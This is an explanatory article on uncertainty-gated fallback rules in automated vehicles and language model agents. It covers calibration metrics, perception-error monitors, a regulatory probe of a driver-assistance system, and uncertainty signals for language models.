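# Uncertainty-gated fallback in automated driving and in language model agents

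## What an uncertainty-gated fallback is

An uncertainty-gated fallback is a rule that makes a system switch from its normal behaviour to a more cautious one when its estimated uncertainty is too high. Engineers build such rules into automated vehicles and language model agents.

A car is driving itself through heavy rain at night. Its cameras pick up an upright shape near the kerb, and the detection software gives a probability of 0.55 that the shape is a pedestrian. Under the limits the designers set, this is too uncertain either to treat the shape as a pedestrian or to rule one out, so the car slows to walking pace. If the shape stays ambiguous, the car stops and sends a request to an assistant in a control room, who looks at the camera picture and answers.

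Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete the record of a customer who closed an account, and the agent's search of the company's customer database returns two records under the same name. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to its preferred choice. The program around the model does not run deletions when confidence is that low, so it withholds the command and asks the employee which record to delete.

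Both cases have the same four parts. The *estimate* is a number that measures how uncertain the system's current output is. The *gate* is the rule that turns this number into a decision to continue or fall back. The *fallback action* is what the system does instead of continuing. In these cases, the car slows and stops, and the database program withholds the deletion. The *receiver* is the person or system that gets the unresolved problem, here the assistant and the employee. A gate can fail by causing a *false alarm*, which is an unnecessary fallback, or by allowing a *missed trigger*, which is a needed fallback that did not happen.

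*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on the safe deployment of language model agents, describes nearly the same division. In the middle layer of the architecture, a monitor estimates the state of the world and computes the probability that this state lies outside the permitted conditions. A rule then gives a verdict, and a fallback component selects normal operation, degraded operation or a pre-planned safe state, which can include a human takeover. The verdict is deterministic, though it depends on an estimate. Probabilities are used only upstream, to help set margins and thresholds.

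### Driving: levels, domains and stopped states

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. Its software usually works as a chain of four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Because each stage uses the output of earlier ones, a mistake in perception affects all the later stages.

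*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing still, while the perception software has only sensor data from which to form hypotheses about the person's state. The paper models the remaining uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible states. Some perception software outputs such a distribution, but other software outputs only a single best guess, and engineers have to reason about its uncertainty from test results. Those results are less suited to a gate because they describe an average over many cases, and the gate has to act on the current one.

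*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), better known as SAE J3016, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and provides the common vocabulary for who does what. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for fallback. At both levels, the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving while engaged, including watching the road. At Level 3, it can rely on a person, the *fallback-ready user*, to respond when it needs to hand over. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the user then drives on or brings the vehicle to a stop. This transfer is a *handover*, and the timed request that begins it is a *transition demand*. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to perform the fallback itself.

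ISO/SAE illustrate Level 3 with a traffic-jam feature that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and hands control to the user, who steers around it. Their Level 4 example is a driverless city vehicle that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. Some Level 3 systems can also stop by themselves when a free shoulder is available, but they remain Level 3 because this fallback works only in some circumstances. A Level 4 design may let a user take over, or may prevent this when it would raise the risk of a crash.

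The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and places, in which an ADS is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also lists time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, below 60 km/h and without snow. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the ODD from a static description into something a vehicle can monitor as it drives, so that the vehicle reduces its performance before it reaches the ODD's limits.

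A *minimal risk condition* (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that an ADS or a user tries to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) is the set of driving actions that leads to that state. The wording is changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, a document from the UN's rule-making on automated driving, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

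A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the least risky state for the current situation and need not be a safe one, as Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction, citing Stolte and colleagues for the point that a stopped vehicle is not in a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. ISO/SAE accept a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel as an MRC, as well as one outside the active lanes.

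Under the ISO/SAE definition, fallback is needed after an exit from the ODD or a system failure that prevents reliable driving. The car in the rain may have had neither, since its sensors work and its ODD may well include rain. An uncertainty gate covers this case, and it can lead to milder actions than a stop. The European Commission's broader term, "control strategy", includes temporary speed restrictions and remote intervention as well as the MRM. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance advises or confirms while the ADS keeps driving.

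### Language model agents

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot act, a point Weber (2026) stresses in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. The model can only write a request to use a *tool*, such as a database search or a program that runs code. The surrounding software, often called the harness, holds the passwords and functions, carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model. A *language model agent* is a model that pursues a task over many such steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Weber uses "agent" more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, even without tools.

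*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one pass of the loop in a small research prototype. The harness first assembles the context from the standing instructions, the task description and a memory of what has happened so far. It sends this text to the model, which returns either a tool request or a signal that it has finished. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to memory and begins the next pass. When the model signals that it has finished, the harness returns the final response to the user. A cap on the number of passes prevents the loop from running indefinitely.

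In the database case, the model first requests a search by name, which returns two records, and then requests the deletion of one of them. Neither record has changed yet because the harness has not run the deletion, and this gap between request and execution is a natural place for a gate. Weber describes workflow products with a similar check, in which a person inspects an intermediate result only if the decision is critical or its confidence falls below a threshold. An agent that falls back may *abstain* (decline to answer or act), *escalate* (pass the decision to a person or a stronger model) or *pause* (stop acting while keeping the task open).

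An agent's uncertainty can concern one step or the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalises the agent's loop as a chain of actions, observations and environment states, and defines an uncertainty for each turn and another for the full trajectory. The two can differ widely. If each of fifty steps succeeded independently with probability 0.98, all fifty would succeed only about 36% of the time, yet a gate based on single-step uncertainty would not trigger at any step. Part of the environment is also hidden from the agent, which can read its own log in full but can see the database only through tool calls.

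### Noise, missing knowledge and distribution shift

A probability of 0.55 can have two different causes. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, rain and darkness may leave too little information in the image for even an ideal model to tell what it shows. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The image may be clear, but the training data may have contained hardly any people carrying large umbrellas.

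The usual test for epistemic uncertainty is whether more data would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) quotes the field's most-cited definition, from Kendall and Gal in 2017, under which epistemic uncertainty is the part that "can be explained away given enough data". The test is harder to apply when a model is too simple to represent the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools that disagree about the resulting error. One calls it aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from that class of model, while the other denies this because a better class of model would remove it.

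The source of the extra data also matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* identifies uncertainty that is due to a lack of knowledge, but that one sample from elsewhere can remove when no amount of data from the place of use can. For example, if every worker at a depot wears an orange vest, no amount of footage from that depot can show whether a detector responds to people or to vests, but a single picture of a worker without a vest could.

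*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing these two categories with a decision-theoretic account, in which the measure of uncertainty depends on the decision being made and the losses attached to it. This account suits a gate because a gate is a decision. The older distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, provided one considers what the system can still find out. More training would not reveal which of two people with the same name the employee meant, so the ambiguity is irreducible in the usual sense, but asking the employee would resolve it. Oh and colleagues criticize earlier work on agents for neglecting this kind of reduction through interaction.

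*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model is used and those in its training and calibration data. The inputs may change, as when a vehicle trained in a dry region drives in snow. The right answer for a given input may also change, as when a company redefines what counts as a closed account. Czarnecki and Salay add that sensors can cause a shift too. For example, a slightly misaligned camera produces unfamiliar images of a familiar street.

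Epistemic uncertainty matters most under such a shift. The training data contain familiar kinds of noise, so a model can learn how often a blurred upright shape turns out to be a person, and its score of 0.55 can be right on average. They contain no such record for an unfamiliar input, but the model still returns a score, which may be high. An uncertainty estimate that captured only the noise in the image would miss this problem.

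A distribution shift is also different from an exit from the ODD. A vehicle can be well inside the ODD, which people specify, and still meet conditions far outside the training data. Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons for an MRM separates events the design did not consider from failures and ODD limits. In this category they put situations "beyond imagination" and combinations that designers excluded as too improbable, and they label both epistemic uncertainties.

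### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

An uncertainty estimate can be good in two different ways, as a small example shows. Suppose a system makes ten predictions, seven of them correct, and two methods, A and B, each assign a confidence to every prediction.

| Prediction | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
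| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | no | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 7 | yes | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 8 | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 9 | no | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10 | no | 0.90 | 0.60 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are correct. Score B is perfectly calibrated because four of the five predictions at 0.80 are correct, as are three of the five at 0.60. Score A averages 0.945, but only 70% of the predictions are correct.

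The *expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on this. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. With bins 0.1 wide, all ten of A's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.945| = 0.245. B's scores fall in two bins, and in each the average score equals the accuracy, so its ECE is 0. ECE depends partly on the choice of bins, and a reliable measurement needs far more than ten predictions.

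*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks errors below correct outputs, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Score A misorders two of these pairs, because error 6 ranks above predictions 7 and 8, so its AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. Score B orders eight pairs correctly, ties ten and misorders three, so its AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62.

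So A ranks errors well but is badly calibrated, and B is the reverse. An extreme case of B's pattern is a score of 0.70 for every prediction. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a gate cannot use it to pick out the predictions more likely to be wrong. Papers do not always distinguish calibration from ranking. Oh and colleagues require a "calibrated agent" to have lower uncertainty, on average, for trajectories that earn a higher reward. This is a condition on ranking, and score A would satisfy it despite its high ECE.

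The *risk-coverage curve* shows how useful a ranking is to a gate that lets the most confident predictions through first. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the gate lets through, and *risk* is the share of those that are wrong. At 50% coverage, A has a risk of 0% and B has a risk of 20%. At full coverage, both have a risk of 30% because every prediction passes. Risk can also fall as coverage grows, as A's does from 17% at 60% coverage to 12.5% at 80%.

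Calibration matters when a designer chooses a threshold. A designer who took score A at face value and let through everything at 0.90 or above would pass all ten predictions, with three missed triggers. A threshold of 0.95 would stop all three errors but cause two false alarms. The designer could find that value only by checking A against known outcomes, and a distribution shift can make it wrong again. Score B is calibrated, so a designer can choose a threshold of 0.70 directly, although that gate still passes error 9 and stops three correct predictions.

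## How a driving system estimates that its perception may be wrong

The car in the rain had a single number, a probability of 0.55, but a driving system can estimate uncertainty at several points between its sensors and its planner. Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The camera image goes into a neural network called an object detector. The detector's early layers, the backbone, turn the pixels into *activations*, grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. Its last layers, the head, output many candidate boxes, each with coordinates and a score for every class of object. The software then deletes candidates that score below a threshold. It also deletes duplicates that overlap a better-scoring box, a step called non-maximum suppression. A second detector does the same with the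 lidar points. A fusion step merges the two lists of objects, a tracker links each object to its position in earlier frames, and the planner receives the result.

Software can look for signs of error at any of these stages. It can check the raw image for fog or dirt, compare the activations with those from training, compute an uncertainty from the head's output, compare the camera's list with the lidar's, or watch for objects that vanish between frames. Czarnecki and Salay name seven sources of perceptual uncertainty and recommend assessing four of them while the car drives: how much of the object is visible, the properties of the sensors, what the model has learned, and whether the current situation resembles the training data. The other three (an ambiguous definition of the class, gaps in the development data, and labelling mistakes) arise before the car is on the road.

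### Scores, entropy and variance

The cheapest number is the class score. A detector that has to choose one of C classes usually applies the softmax function to its raw outputs z:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The results are positive and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities, although nothing in the formula guarantees that they are calibrated. Software usually takes the highest one as the detector's confidence. *Entropy* uses the whole set of scores:

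H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. Computing either number takes a few arithmetic operations per box and no extra run of the network.

Box positions are continuous, so they need a different treatment. In *direct modelling*, the network outputs a variance σ² for each coordinate as well as its estimate μ. If y is the true value, training minimises

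(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the second term, so the network learns to predict a large variance where its errors tend to be large, such as at the hidden end of a partly visible vehicle. A team from Bosch and Ulm University chose this approach for a lidar detector in *Can We Trust You?* (2019) because it needs little extra computation and can improve detection accuracy. The predicted variance captures only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may still be small for an unfamiliar object.

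### Repeated runs and ensembles

The standard methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty date from 2016 and 2017. Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, and Kendall and Gal showed how to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in networks that interpret images.

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network T times, which gives T slightly different outputs. The average of these outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. As justification, *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference.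 Each run then acts as a draw from the networks that the training data make plausible. The method needs up to T times as much computation for every frame.

A *deep ensemble* is a set of T separately trained networks with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Their outputs tend to be similar where the training data constrain them and can diverge elsewhere. An ensemble multiplies the memory required and the computation for training and for each frame, but its members can run in parallel. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *SOTIF Entropy* that Monte Carlo dropout needs more samples than an ensemble does.

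With either method, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + D

Here p_t is the output of network or run t, and p̄ is the average of all T outputs. The first part is the average entropy of the individual outputs and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, D, measures how much the outputs disagree and stands for epistemic uncertainty. In this made-up example, five networks score two shapes as "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian", with entropy in bits:

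| Shape | Five pedestrian scores | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.95, 0.75, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

A gate based on the average score would treat the two shapes alike, although only the second shows a gap in what the networks have learned. The split can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, which keeps D near zero.

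Peng and colleagues built a five-network ensemble because a detector can mistake a street cleaner bending down in a striped uniform for a traffic cone. Their detector, a small version of YOLOv5, makes a separate yes-or-no judgement for each of eleven classes. They compute a two-way entropy for each class from its score averaged across the networks, then add up the eleven entropies. The sum measures total uncertainty, although they call it epistemic, and it reaches its maximum even when all five networks agree on 0.5 for every class. They then multiply it by 1 + 0.1 × (5 − d), where d is the number of networks that detected the object. If only two networks detect an object, its entropy rises by 30%.

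On a 538-frame video of the street cleaner, the warnings were right 97.7% of the time. On a more varied set of over 1,000 difficult frames, Peng and colleagues report 90.0% accuracy in identifying perception risk and a 10.8% false alarm rate. Their first version processed 20 frames per second. After they rewrote it in C++ and ran the five networks in parallel, it reached 100 frames per second on recorded video and about 30 with a live camera, on a single consumer graphics card. The amount of computation a small ensemble needs is therefore no longer prohibitive.

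*Single-pass methods* try to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one run. Deep evidential regression makes the network output four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, for each coordinate. The estimate is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). ν works like a count of the observations behind the estimate, so a larger ν means less epistemic uncertainty. But ν is itself a learned output, and nothing forces it to be small when the input is unfamiliar. Another method, error propagation, passes variances through the network layer by layer along with the activations.

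### Missed objects

A detector attaches all these numbers to boxes. If every candidate box around a pedestrian scores below the threshold, the software deletes them all, and the planner receives an empty stretch of road with no uncertainty attached. The penalty in Peng and colleagues' ensemble helps when some of the five networks detect the object, but it can't be applied if all five miss it.

To treat a lack of detections as evidence that the road is empty, a planner would need the detector's miss rate, which is the probability that it detects nothing when an object is present. Detectors do not normally supply this. *SAFARI* (2026) describes the same gap in an inspection robot that searches for litter and other objects. The robot can weight each detection by its confidence, but it has no calibrated miss rate for weighting the absence of a detection.

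When a detector misses an object, its internal outputs sometimes still contain evidence of it. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) attributes each of 15,215 misses by a detector of drones to one cause. In 67.6% of them, the detector had found the object but scored it below the threshold, and in 21.7% the box was too badly placed to count. Non-maximum suppression had removed the box in 8.7%, and the remaining 2.0% had no overlapping prediction. The shares may be quite different for pedestrians, because the study covered only drones and used an event camera, which records changes in brightness. A lower threshold would recover some of the misses but would also let through more false boxes, a trade-off that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes for aircraft landing systems. Misses matter most in unfamiliar conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*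 (2026) cites a detector that erred mostly by missing objects when it was moved from one driving dataset to another.

One response is to train a second model, a monitor, to predict when the detector will miss an object. Earlier monitors predicted the detector's average precision on each frame, but *LFA* (2026) points out that averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. Newer monitors instead learn to predict whether the detector missed any object in the frame.

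In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built such a monitor for a lidar detector and tested it on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors. The detector's own confidence, measured by the highest score in the frame, was worse than chance at identifying these errors, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues say this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and more objects produce a higher top score.

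Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor uses the detector's early and middle activations instead of its boxes. It computes five statistics for each channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network uses these statistics from four successive frames to output the probability of a miss. Its AUROC is 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that uses one frame. The network takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the extraction of the statistics. But to catch 95% of the error frames, it also has to flag 76% of the others. On this test set, that means about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones, so about 18% of flagged frames contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. They recommend using the monitor to supplement other evidence rather than as an alarm on its own.

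Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, got much better results for people in everyday photographs. They combined the activations of a YOLOv8 detector with a summary of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training pushes the two representations to point in the same direction when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone, so the angle between them serves as the warning signal. With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, up from 64.3% without the monitor. The AUROC was 0.929. In pictures of rain, snow and fog, the gain shrank to about five percentage points.

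This result may differ from the lidar result because DINO adds information that the detector does not have. The photographs may also make the task easier, since a picture of a crowd almost always contains someone the detector missed. Using DINO requires a second large network, whose delay Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

### Image quality and novelty

An *input monitor* judges the sensor data and leaves the detector's output aside. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, developed one for cameras in driver assistance systems (ADAS). It covers twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, exposure shift, defocus blur, motion blur, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), sensor noise, compression artefacts and lens occlusion. Real driving images rarely come with a measured severity,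 so Aher added artificial degradations of known severity, from 0 to 1, to images from the KITTI driving dataset. A compact network learns to estimate the severity s_i of each kind from a single image, and a formula combines the estimates into a health index:

H = Π_i (1 − s_i)^(a_i)

The exponent a_i reflects how dangerous Aher considers each degradation, from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for lens occlusion. A severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.76 for compression and to 0.52 for lens occlusion. Because the factors multiply, one severe fault is enough to lower the index. Aher labels values of 0.9 and above healthy and values below 0.6 critical, but stresses that each vehicle type needs its own limits. The network also outputs a map of the unreliable parts of the image, so that software can give less weight to a detection behind a smear on the lens. The network processes one image in about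 2.3 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card.

To test whether the warning comes early enough, Aher raised the severity of each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran a YOLOv8 detector on the same images. Aher counted the detector as failed once its average precision had dropped by a fifth, and counted an index below 0.8 as a warning. The detector failed under seven of the twelve degradations, and in all seven the warning came before the failure, by an average of 0.47 severity units (from 0.10 for motion blur to 0.90 for compression). Three standard image-quality scores and YOLOv8's own confidence gave no warning before the failure, while a novelty detector gave one 0.19 units before it.

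These leads are hard to translate to the road because they are measured in severity, not time. Fog may thicken over several minutes, while spray from a lorry can cover a lens at once. The monitor also warned under the other five degradations, where the detector never failed. The formula makes early warnings almost inevitable, because even a perfectly accurate index drops below 0.8 at a severity between 0.11 and 0.26, depending on the degradation, whatever the detector does. The lead therefore depends largely on how late the detector fails. The correlation between the index and the detector's accuracy was 0.99 for rain, 0.25 for lens occlusion and −0.91 for defocus blur.

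Aher then applied the monitor, without further training, to DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in bad weather. The monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, so what it had learned from artificial weather carried over to real weather. This test covers only the type of weather, not its severity, which DAWN does not label. Neither the health index nor the warning lead has a comparable check in real conditions.

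A *novelty detector* is more general because it measures how far an input lies from the training data and needs no list of faults. Czarnecki and Salay describe a version in which a network called an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct training images, and a poor reconstruction marks an image as unfamiliar. Other versions measure the distance between the current activations and the nearest ones from training.

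However, novelty does not reliably indicate error. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three novelty detectors as predictors of missed people, and on photographs similar to the training data their AUROCs were between 0.525 and 0.543, close to chance. Many misses happen in ordinary scenes where a person is small or half hidden, and many unusual scenes cause no misses. A gate can still use a novelty detector to recognize when the input is too unlike the training data for the person detector's scores to be trusted, even if it cannot identify which scores are wrong.

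### Cross-checks, time and operating conditions

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) pairs a cross-check between sensors with a novelty detector. The cross-check, called the *function monitor*, compares the object lists of perception models that use different sensors. Camera and lidar differ in range and field of view, so their full lists would constantly differ. The monitor therefore compares only objects in a safe zone around the vehicle. The zone's shape depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The models must agree on each object's class, distance and size, within tolerances from a hazard analysis. If they do not, the monitor raises a flag, and a voting component excludes the outlying model from the fusion step.

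The *anomaly monitor* checks camera images for novelty, using autoencoders and a related method, GANomaly. When it flags a scene, the design calls for switching to simpler software that uses no machine learning. This software clusters the lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the models. A remote control centre handles problems that the vehicle cannot resolve.

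The team tested both monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. For the function monitor, they placed a box with a car poster on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no vehicle class, and the vehicle made an emergency stop when the box came within the safe zone. For the anomaly monitor, a person lay down on the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the vehicle stopped. Once retrained with the recorded data, the perception model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

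Aslam and colleagues report only demonstrations and give no error rates. Their test car ran two perception models, too few to form the majority that the design uses to decide which model is wrong. They had also not yet validated the switch to the simpler software. Still, a cross-check can reveal a missed object when the detector's own scores cannot, because an object detected by only one sensor's model creates a mismatch. It cannot reveal an object that both models miss.

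Consistency over time provides another check, because a parked car does not vanish between two frames. Trackers therefore keep an object through short gaps in detection. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, those five frames would last half a second. A monitor that counts the misses could react well before the ninth, but only if the detector had found the car in the first place.

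*ODD monitors* rely on information about the surroundings instead of the detector. Peng and colleagues describe an early example from 2012, built for the Stadtpilot project, which aimed at automated driving on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany. The system collected data such as rainfall, temperature and wheel speeds, and restricted the vehicle's functions accordingly. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a supervisory layer that narrows the permitted ODD during driving to match what the system can currently do. A map can serve the same purpose by showing whether the road ahead is approved. Such checks need few resources and are easy to verify, but Peng and colleagues object that they do not address the limits of the perception algorithms themselves.

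### What is known about production systems

The estimators and monitors above are research prototypes, tested on datasets, in simulators or in a car park. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has partly described a monitor in customers' cars in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise, not an ADS.

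Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it then released a software update with a "degradation detection system", meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the impairment or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so degradation detection and object detection failed together. Tesla found that a later update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

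In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to describe how the system identifies that its vision is obstructed, giving "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as examples. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

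The public documents establish that the monitor exists, what it is for, and some of the occasions on which it failed. They do not include its method, thresholds or false alarm rate. The rate of missed triggers cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because the count excludes drives when a warning came in time, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

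## How a language model agent's uncertainty is estimated

A language model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using the same softmax function that a detector applies to its classes. These probabilities measure how likely the text is, whereas a detector's score refers to an object. A false sentence can be very probable text, so an uncertainty estimator for a language model has to estimate whether the text is correct, not just how likely it is.

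*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) sorts 120 papers by source of uncertainty, estimation method and stage of the agent's work. Hardly any of the papers from before 2024 concern agents. The basic estimators come from question answering, where a model receives one question and gives one answer.

### Signals from a single answer

The cheapest signal is the probability of the answer itself. For an answer with tokens y_1 to y_n and a question x, its logarithm is

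log p(y | x) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

The negative of this sum is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL). Every token adds to it, which makes longer answers look more uncertain, so software often divides the sum by n. A variant averages the entropy of the token probabilities over all positions. Neither measure needs an extra run of the model, but the software must be able to read the token probabilities. Oh and colleagues note that the providers of most leading models do not supply them consistently.

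Another problem is that the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can each have a low probability even when the model gives almost no weight to any other city.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with a method called P(True). The software shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires token probabilities and one more short run of the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given a suitable prompt.

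*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is a number that the model writes as part of its output, such as "85%". It works with any model and adds about one line of text to the output, but no theory connects the number to the computation that produced the answer. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to write high, round numbers. They also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that found that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out the feature that determined the answer. The model produces its stated confidence by the same kind of process as its explanation, so the number can be right on average and still be uninformative about a particular case.

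Another approach runs the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how much the answers agree. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) gives five to ten as the typical number of samples. The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, uses the whole distribution of answers. A separate language model checks whether two answers imply each other. The software groups answers that do and computes the entropy over the groups.

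Suppose an employee asks the database agent in which month a customer closed an account, and five samples give these answers:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | March |
| 2 | In March | March |
| 3 | The customer closed it in March | March |
| 4 | April | April |
| 5 | It closed in April | April |

All five wordings differ, so the entropy over wordings has its maximum value, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The entropy over meanings is much lower:

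H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

If the fifth answer were "May", the share for March would still be 0.6, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.37 bits because the other two answers would also differ from each other. If all five answers meant March, the entropy would be 0, which would show only that the model is consistent. A model that has learned a wrong date can repeat it in every sample, just as networks trained on the same driving data can all predict the same wrong class.

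A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar monitor works on the same principle. A probe adds almost no computation, so it can run at every step, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models do not have. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run, which avoids repeated sampling. Lin and colleagues found no study that tests whether a probe trained on factual questions also detects an agent's wrong actions.

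| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Depend on wording and length |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short run | Relies on the model's judgement of its own answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | About one line of text | Tends to be too high |
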